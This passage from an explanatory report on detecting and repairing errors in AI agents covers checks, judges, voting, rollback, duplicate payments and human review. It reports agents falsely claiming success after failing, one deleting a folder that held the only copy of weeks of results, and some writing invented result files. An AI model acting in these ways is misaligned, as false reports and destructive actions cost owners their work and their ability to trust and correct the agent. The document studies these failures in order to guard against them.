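Zhao and colleagues found fabricated claims of success in 26% of the failed coding runs they studied. In 84% of these cases, the agent began fabricating at or after the point from which it never recovered, so the fabrication was usually a response to failure rather than its cause.

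An agent can also pass a task's final test and still do damage. *Locating Hidden Failures* describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The agent built the project correctly, so the run counted as solved.

Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the raw records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which a coordinator directs several other agents. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and stopped the coordinator. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Human reviewers had earlier blamed 21 of these 25 failures on one of the other agents, most often the web-browsing agent.

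## Automatic checks before the agent acts

A check that runs before the agent acts can stop an error that neither the agent nor its owner has noticed. Developers can place it at a handoff, at a boundary gate, or just before a payment. The errors it can catch depend on what it compares each value with.

### From the value alone to the thing itself

Three automatic checks could be applied to the workshop's inverted exchange rate, 0.91 where the agent expects 1.10. A format check tests whether the reply is a number, so it rejects "Service under maintenance" but accepts 0.91. A unit check compares the stated unit with the expected one. It catches the inversion if the feed now labels its rate "euros per dollar", but not if the reply is a bare number or still carries the old label. A range check accepts any rate within set bounds. Bounds of 0.5 and 2 would accept 0.91. Bounds of 1.00 and 1.25 would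 reject it, but they would also reject a correct rate whenever the euro is worth less than a dollar, as it was for part of 2022.

These checks use only the reply itself, while a consistency check compares it with other data the agent holds. If Friday's rate was 1.10, a rate of 0.91 is a 17% fall over a weekend, which a 5% limit would catch. The check could also flag that the rate may have been inverted, since 0.91 × 1.10 is almost exactly 1. But once the agent has saved 0.91 as its latest rate, the check will accept another 0.91 on Tuesday.

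A contradiction proves that something is wrong even if nobody knows the correct value. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave open models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, but the check misses a model that accepts only the false claim, because its answers are consistent. When two models both accepted a false claim in their written answers, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of these shared errors, depending on the test.

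A source check compares the value with an independent record, such as the reference rate that the European Central Bank publishes each working day. The check catches 0.91 even after the agent has copied it into its notes. It fails if the second source takes its figures from the first.

An agent can also test its data directly against the environment. For example, it could ask the workshop's bank for a binding quote on a payment of $2.20. The bank would charge about €2.00, not the €2.42 the agent expected. Such tests take time or money, and some are themselves actions, so the agent should keep them small. It could order one bearing and have someone fit it before ordering 700.

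The table applies the same checks to all three of the workshop's errors:

| Check | Rate of 0.91 | Stock figure of 30 | Last year's part number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Unit | Caught if the feed states its new unit | Passes | Passes |
| Range | Passes unless the bounds are tight | Passes | Passes |
| Consistency with the agent's notes | Caught on the first day | Passes if the delivery list has the same mistake | Passes unless the notes contain the new number |
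| Independent record | Caught by the central bank's rate | Caught by the supplier's delivery record | Caught by the current catalog |
| The thing itself | Caught by the bank's quote | Caught by counting the shelf | Caught by fitting one bearing |

Tests against the environment can also check an agent's report of what it did. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs in AppWorld, the set of simulated personal apps. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o, and in each run the agent had reported either success or failure. They had reported success in 76% of the runs, typically after reading data and changing nothing. AppWorld's tests exposed these false reports because they inspect the stored data rather than the agent's report.

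### Provenance labels

To run a source check, a program has to know where a value came from. By the time the agent places an order, its context may hold only the number. A provenance label keeps the origin and history of a value together with the value. For the price of the American bearing, it might store the following:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier | Record 19 |
| Value and unit | 2.00 euros per bearing |
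| How the agent obtained it | Calculated as 2.20 / 1.10 |
| Inputs | Record 17 (catalog page) and record 18 (exchange-rate feed) |
| Dates of the inputs | Catalog page from March, rate from Monday at 8:00 |
| Checks passed | Format and range |

The inputs have their own labels, so a program can trace the price back to the page and the feed. The program can then enforce rules, such as refusing any order that depends on a page more than six months old, or counting two figures from the same feed as one source.

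Labels written into the context can disappear in compaction, as Summer Yue's instruction apparently did. A safer design stores them outside the context and leaves only a record identifier in the text. If the summary says that the bearing costs €2.00 (record 19), ordinary code can confirm that record 19 exists and contains that price. The code can also mark any number without an identifier as unsupported. The small model that copied standing instructions into a separate list used the same principle.

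This works less well when a summary combines many values into a judgment, such as "the American supplier is usually cheaper". The label should then list every record behind the judgment. The harness can identify which records were in the context, but only the model can report which ones it used, and that report may be wrong.

A label also cannot show that a value is true. The label on 0.91 would give the right feed and the right time, but it might give the wrong unit, dollars per euro, because the agent would fill in the unit it expected. A label would be more useful on the note about the cancelled delivery. It would mark the note as the agent's own summary and link to the message in which the supplier said the delivery was delayed, but a person or program would still have to open that message to find the error.

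Barrak recorded every answer in a three-agent pipeline and defined the origin of an error as the earliest stage whose mistake no later agent repaired. Barrak could identify that stage because the test questions had known answers. Without known answers, the same records would show which agent changed an answer, but not whether the change was right.

### When to abstain

An agent abstains when it leaves an action undone and reports what it is missing. It should abstain if it has no exchange rate, or if two independent sources disagree and no rule determines which to use. In less clear cases, the decision depends on how likely the value is to be wrong and how much harm each mistake would do, as it did for pauses on lending platforms.

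Suppose that the workshop's agent places 1,000 orders, of which 50 rest on a wrong value. A checker gives each order a suspicion score, and the agent stops to ask the owner if the score exceeds a threshold. Each stop takes €5 worth of the owner's time, and the owner always finds the error. In this invented example, the results might be:

| Threshold | Wrong orders placed | Needless stops | Total cost if a wrong order loses €70 | Total cost if it loses €1,400 |
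| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never stop | 50 | 0 | €3,500 | €70,000 |
| High | 35 | 5 | €2,550 | €49,100 |
| Medium | 15 | 38 | €1,415 | €21,365 |
| Low | 5 | 190 | €1,525 | €8,175 |

The medium threshold is cheapest when a wrong order wastes €70, as with the inverted rate. If a wrong order wastes €1,400 on useless bearings, the low threshold is much better, although four in five of its stops are unnecessary. An agent may therefore need different thresholds for different actions.

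How well a confidence threshold works depends on the model's confidence scores. If a model is equally confident about 0.91 and 1.10, no threshold will separate them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites Trust-or-Escalate, a 2025 method that uses one model's confidence to decide when to pass a case to a person and offers provable guarantees. A developer has to set any such threshold using cases with known outcomes, and it may not suit a new kind of error.

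### Asking a model to check its own answer

The easiest check to add is a second request to the same model to review its answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model receives no new information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that it usually made answers worse. They had models answer a question, criticize the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds:

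| Model and questions | First answer correct | After two rounds of review | Review stopped once the answer was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column shows why earlier studies reported gains. Their programs compared each answer with the known solution, which an agent doesn't have in real use, and stopped the review as soon as the answer was right. The model therefore could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

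A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples, which rarely show a speaker correcting a mistake.

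These were mostly planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. Noticing the mistake is also only part of the difficulty. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) found that small open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was.

Studies from 2026 show when a second look pays. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, R the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and H the share of correct answers that it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the change in accuracy as

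change = (1 − a) × R − a × H

Automatic revision raises accuracy only if the model's starting accuracy is less than R / (R + H), where R is the share of wrong answers it repairs and H is the share of correct answers it spoils. On school mathematics, the small model Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its correct ones. Since it started at only 17.4% accuracy, it gained 25.5 points. With the same two rates, a model that started above about 65% would lose accuracy, and one that started at 90% would lose almost 14 points. Across 29 open models, automatic revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a reading test, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

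*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for tasks whose answers are easy to check. One was SAT, a puzzle in which the model must find a combination of true and false values that satisfies a list of conditions. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On expert-level exam questions, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

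Some reported gains come from changes in formatting. In one test described in *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a second pass raised a model's score by eight points without changing any answers, because the model put them into a form that the grading program could read.

Reasoning models now flag possible errors in their own steps without being told to. According to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), this helps them find hidden errors, although they often flag correct steps too. Even perfect self-correction would not fix the workshop's order, because the division of $2.20 by 0.91 is correct and a review of the reasoning would confirm it.

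### Language models as judges

Developers often have a second model judge the agent's work. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), researchers at the company Lumivate examined such a judge on an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People read the full transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. In one batch, the judge caught two of nine recurring problems. In another batch, which contained 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 defects.

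The judging model flagged many of the problems. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the contents of the cart or the confirmation of an order. But it could score a conversation only on the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of those 114 under tone of voice. The program that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Adding categories for cart and confirmation errors would help only if someone also connected the scores to the pass-or-fail decision.

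The judge did worst with errors that depended on several messages. One customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's reply, a checker has to compare the allergy with the items in the cart.

Newer models do not necessarily make balanced judges. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had models look for the decisive mistake in recorded runs:

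| Judge | Failed runs said to contain no mistake | Successful runs said to contain one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 models | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | Few |
| o3 | 13 of 47 | Few |
| First human reviewer | 11 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Second human reviewer | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 |

An agent can make a mistake and still succeed, so some of the mistakes the GPT-6 models flagged may have been real. But a gate that stops eight in ten successful runs would soon be useless. The judges also disagreed about where the mistakes were. GPT-5.5 and o3, the two that agreed most, chose the same step in 21 of 57 runs.

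Judges do much better with something to compare against. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini received the correct answers and agreed with human graders on 48 of 50 examples. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a judge with explicit criteria agreed with people on 91.7% of runs in one set. Ordinary code is safer when it can make the comparison. Advani told judges that a run in AppWorld that only reads data cannot have changed anything, a rule that a few lines of code could apply without error. With this and other prompts, the best judge scored only 0.54 at separating false claims of success from honest reports of failure, where guessing scores 0.5.

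A judge can also share the agent's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. A judge that would give the same wrong answer as another model marks that answer as correct. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

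Evidence is mixed on whether judges favor agents from their own model family. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured how often judges marked failed runs on phones as successful, adjusting for how other judges treated the same agents. GPT-5-mini was 11 points more lenient toward its own family with the simplest judging method, but showed no clear bias across all six methods. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was stricter with its own family.

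### What voting cannot remove

If one checker is unreliable, several may do better. Suppose that three checkers are each right 90% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

With five checkers, the majority is right 99.1% of the time.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases the evidence itself misleads every checker, as the inverted rate might. Each checker is still right 90% of the time overall, so it must be right in 94.7% of the other cases (0.90 / 0.95). The majority can be right only in those other cases:

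| Checkers | Independent errors | With a 5% shared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | Almost 95% |

Beyond three checkers, more votes add almost nothing. Chen (2026) describes a general limit in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* If all the models are wrong on the same share β of questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, so β was 5.2% and the highest possible accuracy was 94.8%. Because this estimate of β rests on only 17 failures, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, β was 12.7%.

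Kohli measured how many independent votes a panel is really worth. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so the figures may be worse than they would be for questions of plain fact.

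For two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims, Gorbett and colleagues give the chance that both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent checkers would both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, the rate is five times as high, at 2.5%. The worst case is 5%, when the other checker also makes every error the better one makes.

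Choosing models from different companies did little to stop checkers from accepting the same false claims in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. Their checkers read the internal activity of open models. With one reading method, mixing model families lowered the correlation between checkers from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual checkers mattered more than their family.

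Checking a value against a second source can catch data errors that consulting different models cannot. A single comparison with the central bank's rate is a better check than agreement among five models that all read 0.91 from the same feed.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when errors are random slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how far voting can go in that case, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving 20 disks to another peg takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. An earlier study had found that leading models solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks.

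The researchers used a new call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the new position, which the program passed to the next call. No call included the move history, so self-conditioning could not occur.

To choose each move, the program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If a single answer is correct with probability p and there is only one rival, a lead of k votes selects the correct answer with probability

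1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the task would contain about 1,049 errors without voting. With k = 3, the chance of choosing the wrong answer at a given step is about one in a billion, and the chance of completing all the steps without an error is 99.9%. But if p is below one half at any step, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win at that step.

The program also discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format. Many agent systems try to repair such answers, but Meyerson and colleagues found that they were often a sign of confused reasoning, and that errors rose steeply in answers longer than about 700 tokens. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, because they were rare. The main benefit was that the first two votes were both wrong in fewer steps, which is the kind of shared error that makes voting fail.

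The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed only three votes, but one needed 18, and the researchers could not identify why.

With three votes per step, the task took more than three million model calls. In theory, the number of calls for a task of s steps grows in proportion to s × ln(s), so doubling the length slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Asking for several moves per call instead of one makes the cost grow exponentially with the number of moves, because separate calls rarely produce the same whole sequence. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that choosing GPT-4.1-mini over the other commercial models they considered saved thousands of dollars.

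### Which tasks divide this way

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The strategy was known in advance, each step had one correct answer, and a short description of the disks contained everything needed for the next step. All the data came from inside the puzzle, so no outside feed or web page could introduce errors. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program could also have solved it at almost no cost. They chose it to test the execution of a known plan, and left open how to divide tasks when the model must first find the plan.

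In a smaller test, GPT-4.1-mini agents split multiplication problems into simpler parts themselves and voted on both how to split them and the results. They solved every five-digit problem at the highest settings and about 95% of six-digit ones. Votes are still easy to count in multiplication because it has exact answers. Counting them is harder for tasks such as repairing a program, where two good plans may have no words in common.

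The method therefore seems most useful for work that is too irregular for ordinary code but has a clear answer at each step, such as copying prices from thousands of differently formatted invoices. It is less suited to finding the cause of a software fault, because each discovery changes what the next step should be.

The workshop's agent has a small task that suits voting. It must decide from each supplier's message whether the delivery is on time, delayed or cancelled. Three separate readings of the original message might well have outvoted the one that produced "cancelled". Voting would not have helped if the agent had used its own summary, because all three readings would have repeated the error.

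## Tracing an error and undoing its effects

Some errors pass every check, and the agent may use one in later work before anyone finds it. Repair then has four steps: finding where the error began, listing everything that depends on it, removing or recomputing those items, and dealing with any actions the agent has already taken.

Suppose the workshop's owner finds the false note about the cancelled delivery and deletes it. By then the agent has turned the note into a rule, placed one order under the rule and planned the next:

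| Item | Content | After the owner deletes the note | Repair needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note | Supplier cancelled 270 bearings | Gone | Record that the delivery was late |
| Rule | Order 20% extra from this supplier | Unchanged | Delete it |
| Plan for the next order | 840 bearings | Unchanged | Recalculate: 700 |
| Order already placed | 840 bearings for €1,680 | Unchanged | Return 140, worth €280 |

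The agent stored or sent each item as a separate text, so deleting the note doesn't change the others. The owner should keep the purchase log's entry for 840 bearings, because the return requires it, but mark the quantity as a mistake so the error isn't repeated.

### Finding where the error began

An error often begins before the step where it becomes visible. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHIELDA* that error handling for agents often deals with a failed action but leaves the faulty reasoning behind it in place. In 37 of 88 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues located the fault before the step that people had marked as the decisive mistake, typically three steps before. Usually a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the marked step only acted on it.

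Automatic methods rarely find the exact step that caused a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a test in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. In another test, the causes lay a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, and the strongest method found the exact step in 13.2% of cases.

A run may also contain several errors, some of which caused others. In September 2026, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, used such links to help models find more of the errors in a run:

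1. The researchers collected failed runs whose errors already had labels, such as "formatting error".
2. For each pair of error types A and B, they measured how often A came first when both occurred, and how much more common B was in runs with A than in runs without it. The strength of the link is the square root of the product of these two numbers.
3. They tested the most promising links by having a model remove error A from a run and regenerate the reasoning that followed. If B then became less common, they counted the link as causal.
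4. A model read a failed run and listed its errors, using the links as a guide. In a second request, it looked for further errors that its first list made likely.

Suppose A comes first in 80% of the runs that contain both A and B, and B occurs in 50% of runs with A and 30% of runs without it. The strength of the link is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. This is above the threshold of 0.35 used for TRAIL, one of the two test collections, so the model would receive the link.

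Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the best results on TRAIL. The table gives its F1 score, which falls when a model misses errors or reports false ones, and its accuracy when it had to name both the type and the location of an error:

| Runs | F1 for error types, without links | With links | Type and location both right, without links | With links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General research tasks | 33.5% | 42.1% | 13.7% | 15.3% |
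| Software repair | 26.7% | 39.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

The links helped most models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with them on the research tasks. In the main tests, the links came partly from the same runs that the models diagnosed. When Hou and colleagues tested two models only on runs that had not been used to produce the links, F1 still rose by 1.9 to 12.4 points. The method is better at identifying an error's type than at finding its location, which is where a repair has to start.

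### Following the error forward

Once someone has identified a faulty memory, a program can trace what depends on it if the agent has kept suitable records. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, published such a method in August 2026, called dependency-guided rollback. Their agent keeps provenance labels for its steps as well as its memories. The label on a step lists the memories, claims and tool results it used and the memories it wrote. The repair works like this:

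1. The program starts at the step that wrote the faulty memory, or at the memory itself if no recorded step wrote it.
2. It follows the labels forward to everything that used the memory, directly or indirectly. A step does not count as affected merely because it came later.
3. It keeps any affected claim, plan or answer that also cites at least one unaffected memory, claim or tool result.
4. It deletes the faulty memory. It also takes derived memories out of use if they have no independent support and repeat a detail, such as a date, that appears only in the faulty memory.
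5. It marks the remaining affected steps as invalid, reruns those that could influence the final answer, and has the agent write a new answer.

The third step saves work but can preserve a mistake, because the program keeps a whole plan if even one of its sources is unaffected. The workshop's plan to order 840 bearings rests on the false rule and on the supplier's current price, so the program keeps it even though the price doesn't justify the quantity. Wang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Without the third step, the program repaired 88.0% of tasks instead of 85.3%, but it lost a few harmless memories and made more model calls.

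The main test used GPT-4o on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks. The researchers planted faults that changed the agent's answer. The main fault was a corrupted value in 42 tasks, a mistake in a summary of earlier memories in 40, a memory about a different user in 34, and an old memory that an update had failed to remove in the other 34. Every repair method started with the faulty memories already identified.

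In one shopping task, a corrupted memory gave a store's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended another store at $66.95. Deleting the memory did not supply the correct price. The dependency-guided program also reran the price comparison, and it was the only method that produced the right answer.

To test whether a repair lasted, the researchers gave the repaired memory to a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request. The fourth column below combines the two results before it. It is approximate because they excluded repeats they could not judge.

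| Repair method | Right after repair | Of these, wrong on the repeat | Right both times | Harmless memories kept | Model calls per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the memories used in affected steps | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Delete all memories | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
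| Dependency-guided, rerunning nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Dependency-guided rollback repaired the most answers at first and needed 42% fewer model calls than a repair planned by a language model, but fewer of its repairs lasted. Most of the repairs that didn't last involved old memories that had survived an update. The method corrected the answer in 94.1% of tasks with such memories, but 78.1% of the corrected answers were wrong again when the task was repeated. This may be because a failed update also leaves the new fact missing, so deleting the old one is not enough.

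With two newer models, errors returned less often after dependency-guided rollback than after a repair planned by the model (9.1% against 10.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and 6.1% against 19.6% for Qwen3.6-27B), so rollback's disadvantage may be specific to GPT-4o. The main test also provides little evidence about removing derived memories, such as the workshop's rule, because the program classified 141 of 143 possible cases as independently supported and took none out of use.

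### Rollback, replay and compensation

Rollback restores a saved copy of the agent's state from before the error, and replay runs the later steps again. Compensation is a new action, such as a refund, that offsets one that cannot be undone. For the workshop, rollback can restore last month's notes and replay can recalculate the next order as 700. The 840 bearings already ordered require compensation, in this case returning 140 of them. Compensation can fail, for example if the supplier refuses returns.

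Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that rollback would have sufficed in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan, task description or stopping rule that the agent would have followed again after the rollback. In the other four, the error had spread beyond the agent's own copy of the state. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgments. In 92 of the runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, so rollback would probably suffice less often for agents that spend money.

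Rollback can also cause a new error. If it erases the workshop agent's record of an order, the agent may place the order again. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study that demonstrated double payments after a rollback. One defense is to log completed actions outside the state that rollback restores, so the harness can return the logged result instead of repeating the action. Another is to hold outgoing actions in a queue until they pass a check, which leaves nothing to undo but delays every order.

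### Why a repeated request can pay twice

Suppose the agent pays a supplier €1,400 and the bank's confirmation never arrives. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the bank had never received the request. If it sends the request again, it may pay twice.

The usual protection against duplicate payments is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. The bank carries out at most one request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result. An ordinary program can resend an identical request, but a language model writes it again and might change "Invoice 118, bearings" to "Bearings, invoice 118". If the software computes the key from this text, the key changes too, and the bank makes a second payment. The harness should therefore create one key per intended payment, save it before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry, however the model words the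 request.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on six simulated services in September 2026, including billing, email and software deployment. The strongest models had instructions to perform each action exactly once, but how often they duplicated one depended on the fault:

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate, strongest models |
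| --- | --- | --- |
| The service carried it out, but the confirmation was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service was still processing it | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

In the first case, the agent could look up the payment and see that it had gone through. In the second, it found no payment and resent the request, and both payments then went through. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. An empty payment list looks the same whether the request was lost or is still on its way. An agent that always finishes the job must resend at some point, and if the original request is slow enough, it will arrive after the agent has resent it.

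When every service accepted keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had either omitted the key on its first attempt or changed it on the retry. In 90% of the runs with duplicates, the agents reported that they had completed the task. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

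Keys prevent duplicates only if the service recognizes them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 tasks in which a confirmation went missing. Simple retries duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials. Adding keys lowered this only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services recognized them. Those three had no duplicates. A log kept by the agent's own software barely helped, at 51.7%, because it could not show whether the service had carried out the request.

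### How the error message reaches the model

A timeout reaches the model as text, and the placement of that text affects whether the model retries. In November 2026, Woo and colleagues tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary failure, to correct it if the error named a wrong value, and to stop and tell the user if the agent could not fix the problem. They compared five ways of delivering the same error:

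| Failed call and its error message | Advice on what to do next |
| --- | --- |
| Kept | None, as is usual |
| Kept | Added to the error message |
| Removed | In a note about the failure, usually added to the user's earlier message |
| Removed | In the same note, as a new user message |
| Kept | In the same note, as a new user message after the failure |

With the usual method, five of the first six models retried the call after at most 37% of temporary failures. When the researchers removed the failed call and described the error in a note, these five almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors.

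This change had the opposite effect on Llama models when they needed to stop. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unfixable errors with the usual method, but after only 2% when the failed call was removed and the note was put in the user's earlier message. When the call remained and the note followed as a new message, it stopped every time. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B stopped in none of 60 cases, even when told not to call any tool again.

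Keeping the call and adding a new message is therefore the safer choice, though not the best for every model. Excluding the two Llama models that had failed to stop, it did no better on average than removing the call. In recorded sessions of a real coding agent, it led to the right action in 56% to 58% of cases, about 34 percentage points more than the usual method.

Woo and colleagues then built this method into the software that runs the model, so the software had to recognize each error itself. On ToolMaze, a test with planted tool failures, success after visible errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of these errors. An alternative program that was given the type of every planted fault scored 17 to 19 points higher still. On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet,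 the method made no measurable difference.

In another test, a coding agent tried to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the new method, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in seven runs and wrote a file of invented results in five.

Advising an agent to retry a payment is dangerous because the first attempt may have succeeded. Woo and colleagues recommend advising retries only for calls that read data or are safe to repeat. After the workshop's €1,400 payment times out, the message should tell the agent to resend the request with its original key or, if the bank doesn't accept keys, to ask the owner before paying again.

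## What human checks catch and where to place them

When the agent asks whether to repeat a €1,400 payment, the workshop's owner can look at the bank account and answer. People can catch errors that every program accepts. In Wu's assistant, people reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures. But people sometimes approve work without checking it, so it matters when and how they review it.

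### Four forms of review

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, check a random sample of finished work, look only at cases that set off an alarm, or notice mistakes while using the output.

| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | Cost | Errors that get past |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before an action | One proposed action, often with the agent's own explanation | An interruption and a delay for each action | Wrong values that look normal |
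| Sampling finished work | A few outputs, with time to open their sources | Several minutes per output | Everything outside the sample |
| Review on an alarm | The flagged case and the reason for the flag | Low if false alarms are rare | Any error that sets off no alarm |
| Regular reading as a user | The finished product in ordinary use | Little, since the reader needs the output anyway | Plausible errors, and errors in work nobody reads |

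An approval request for the order with last year's part number would show 700 bearings, a price of €1,400 and the part number. It would look right to an owner who didn't know the current number by heart. An owner who picked this order for a sample could find the mismatch by checking the current catalog, though perhaps only after the delivery. The error would not set off an alarm. The mechanic who tried to fit the first bearing would certainly find it, but by then the workshop would have paid for all 700.

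### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported a case in which several people handled a false claim before anyone checked its origin. As Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe it, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN's four unnamed sources gave this account:

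1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and produced the false claim about nuclear components.
3. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to put the answer into the format of a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.
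4. Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and stopped the operation.

According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN's text at length, two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

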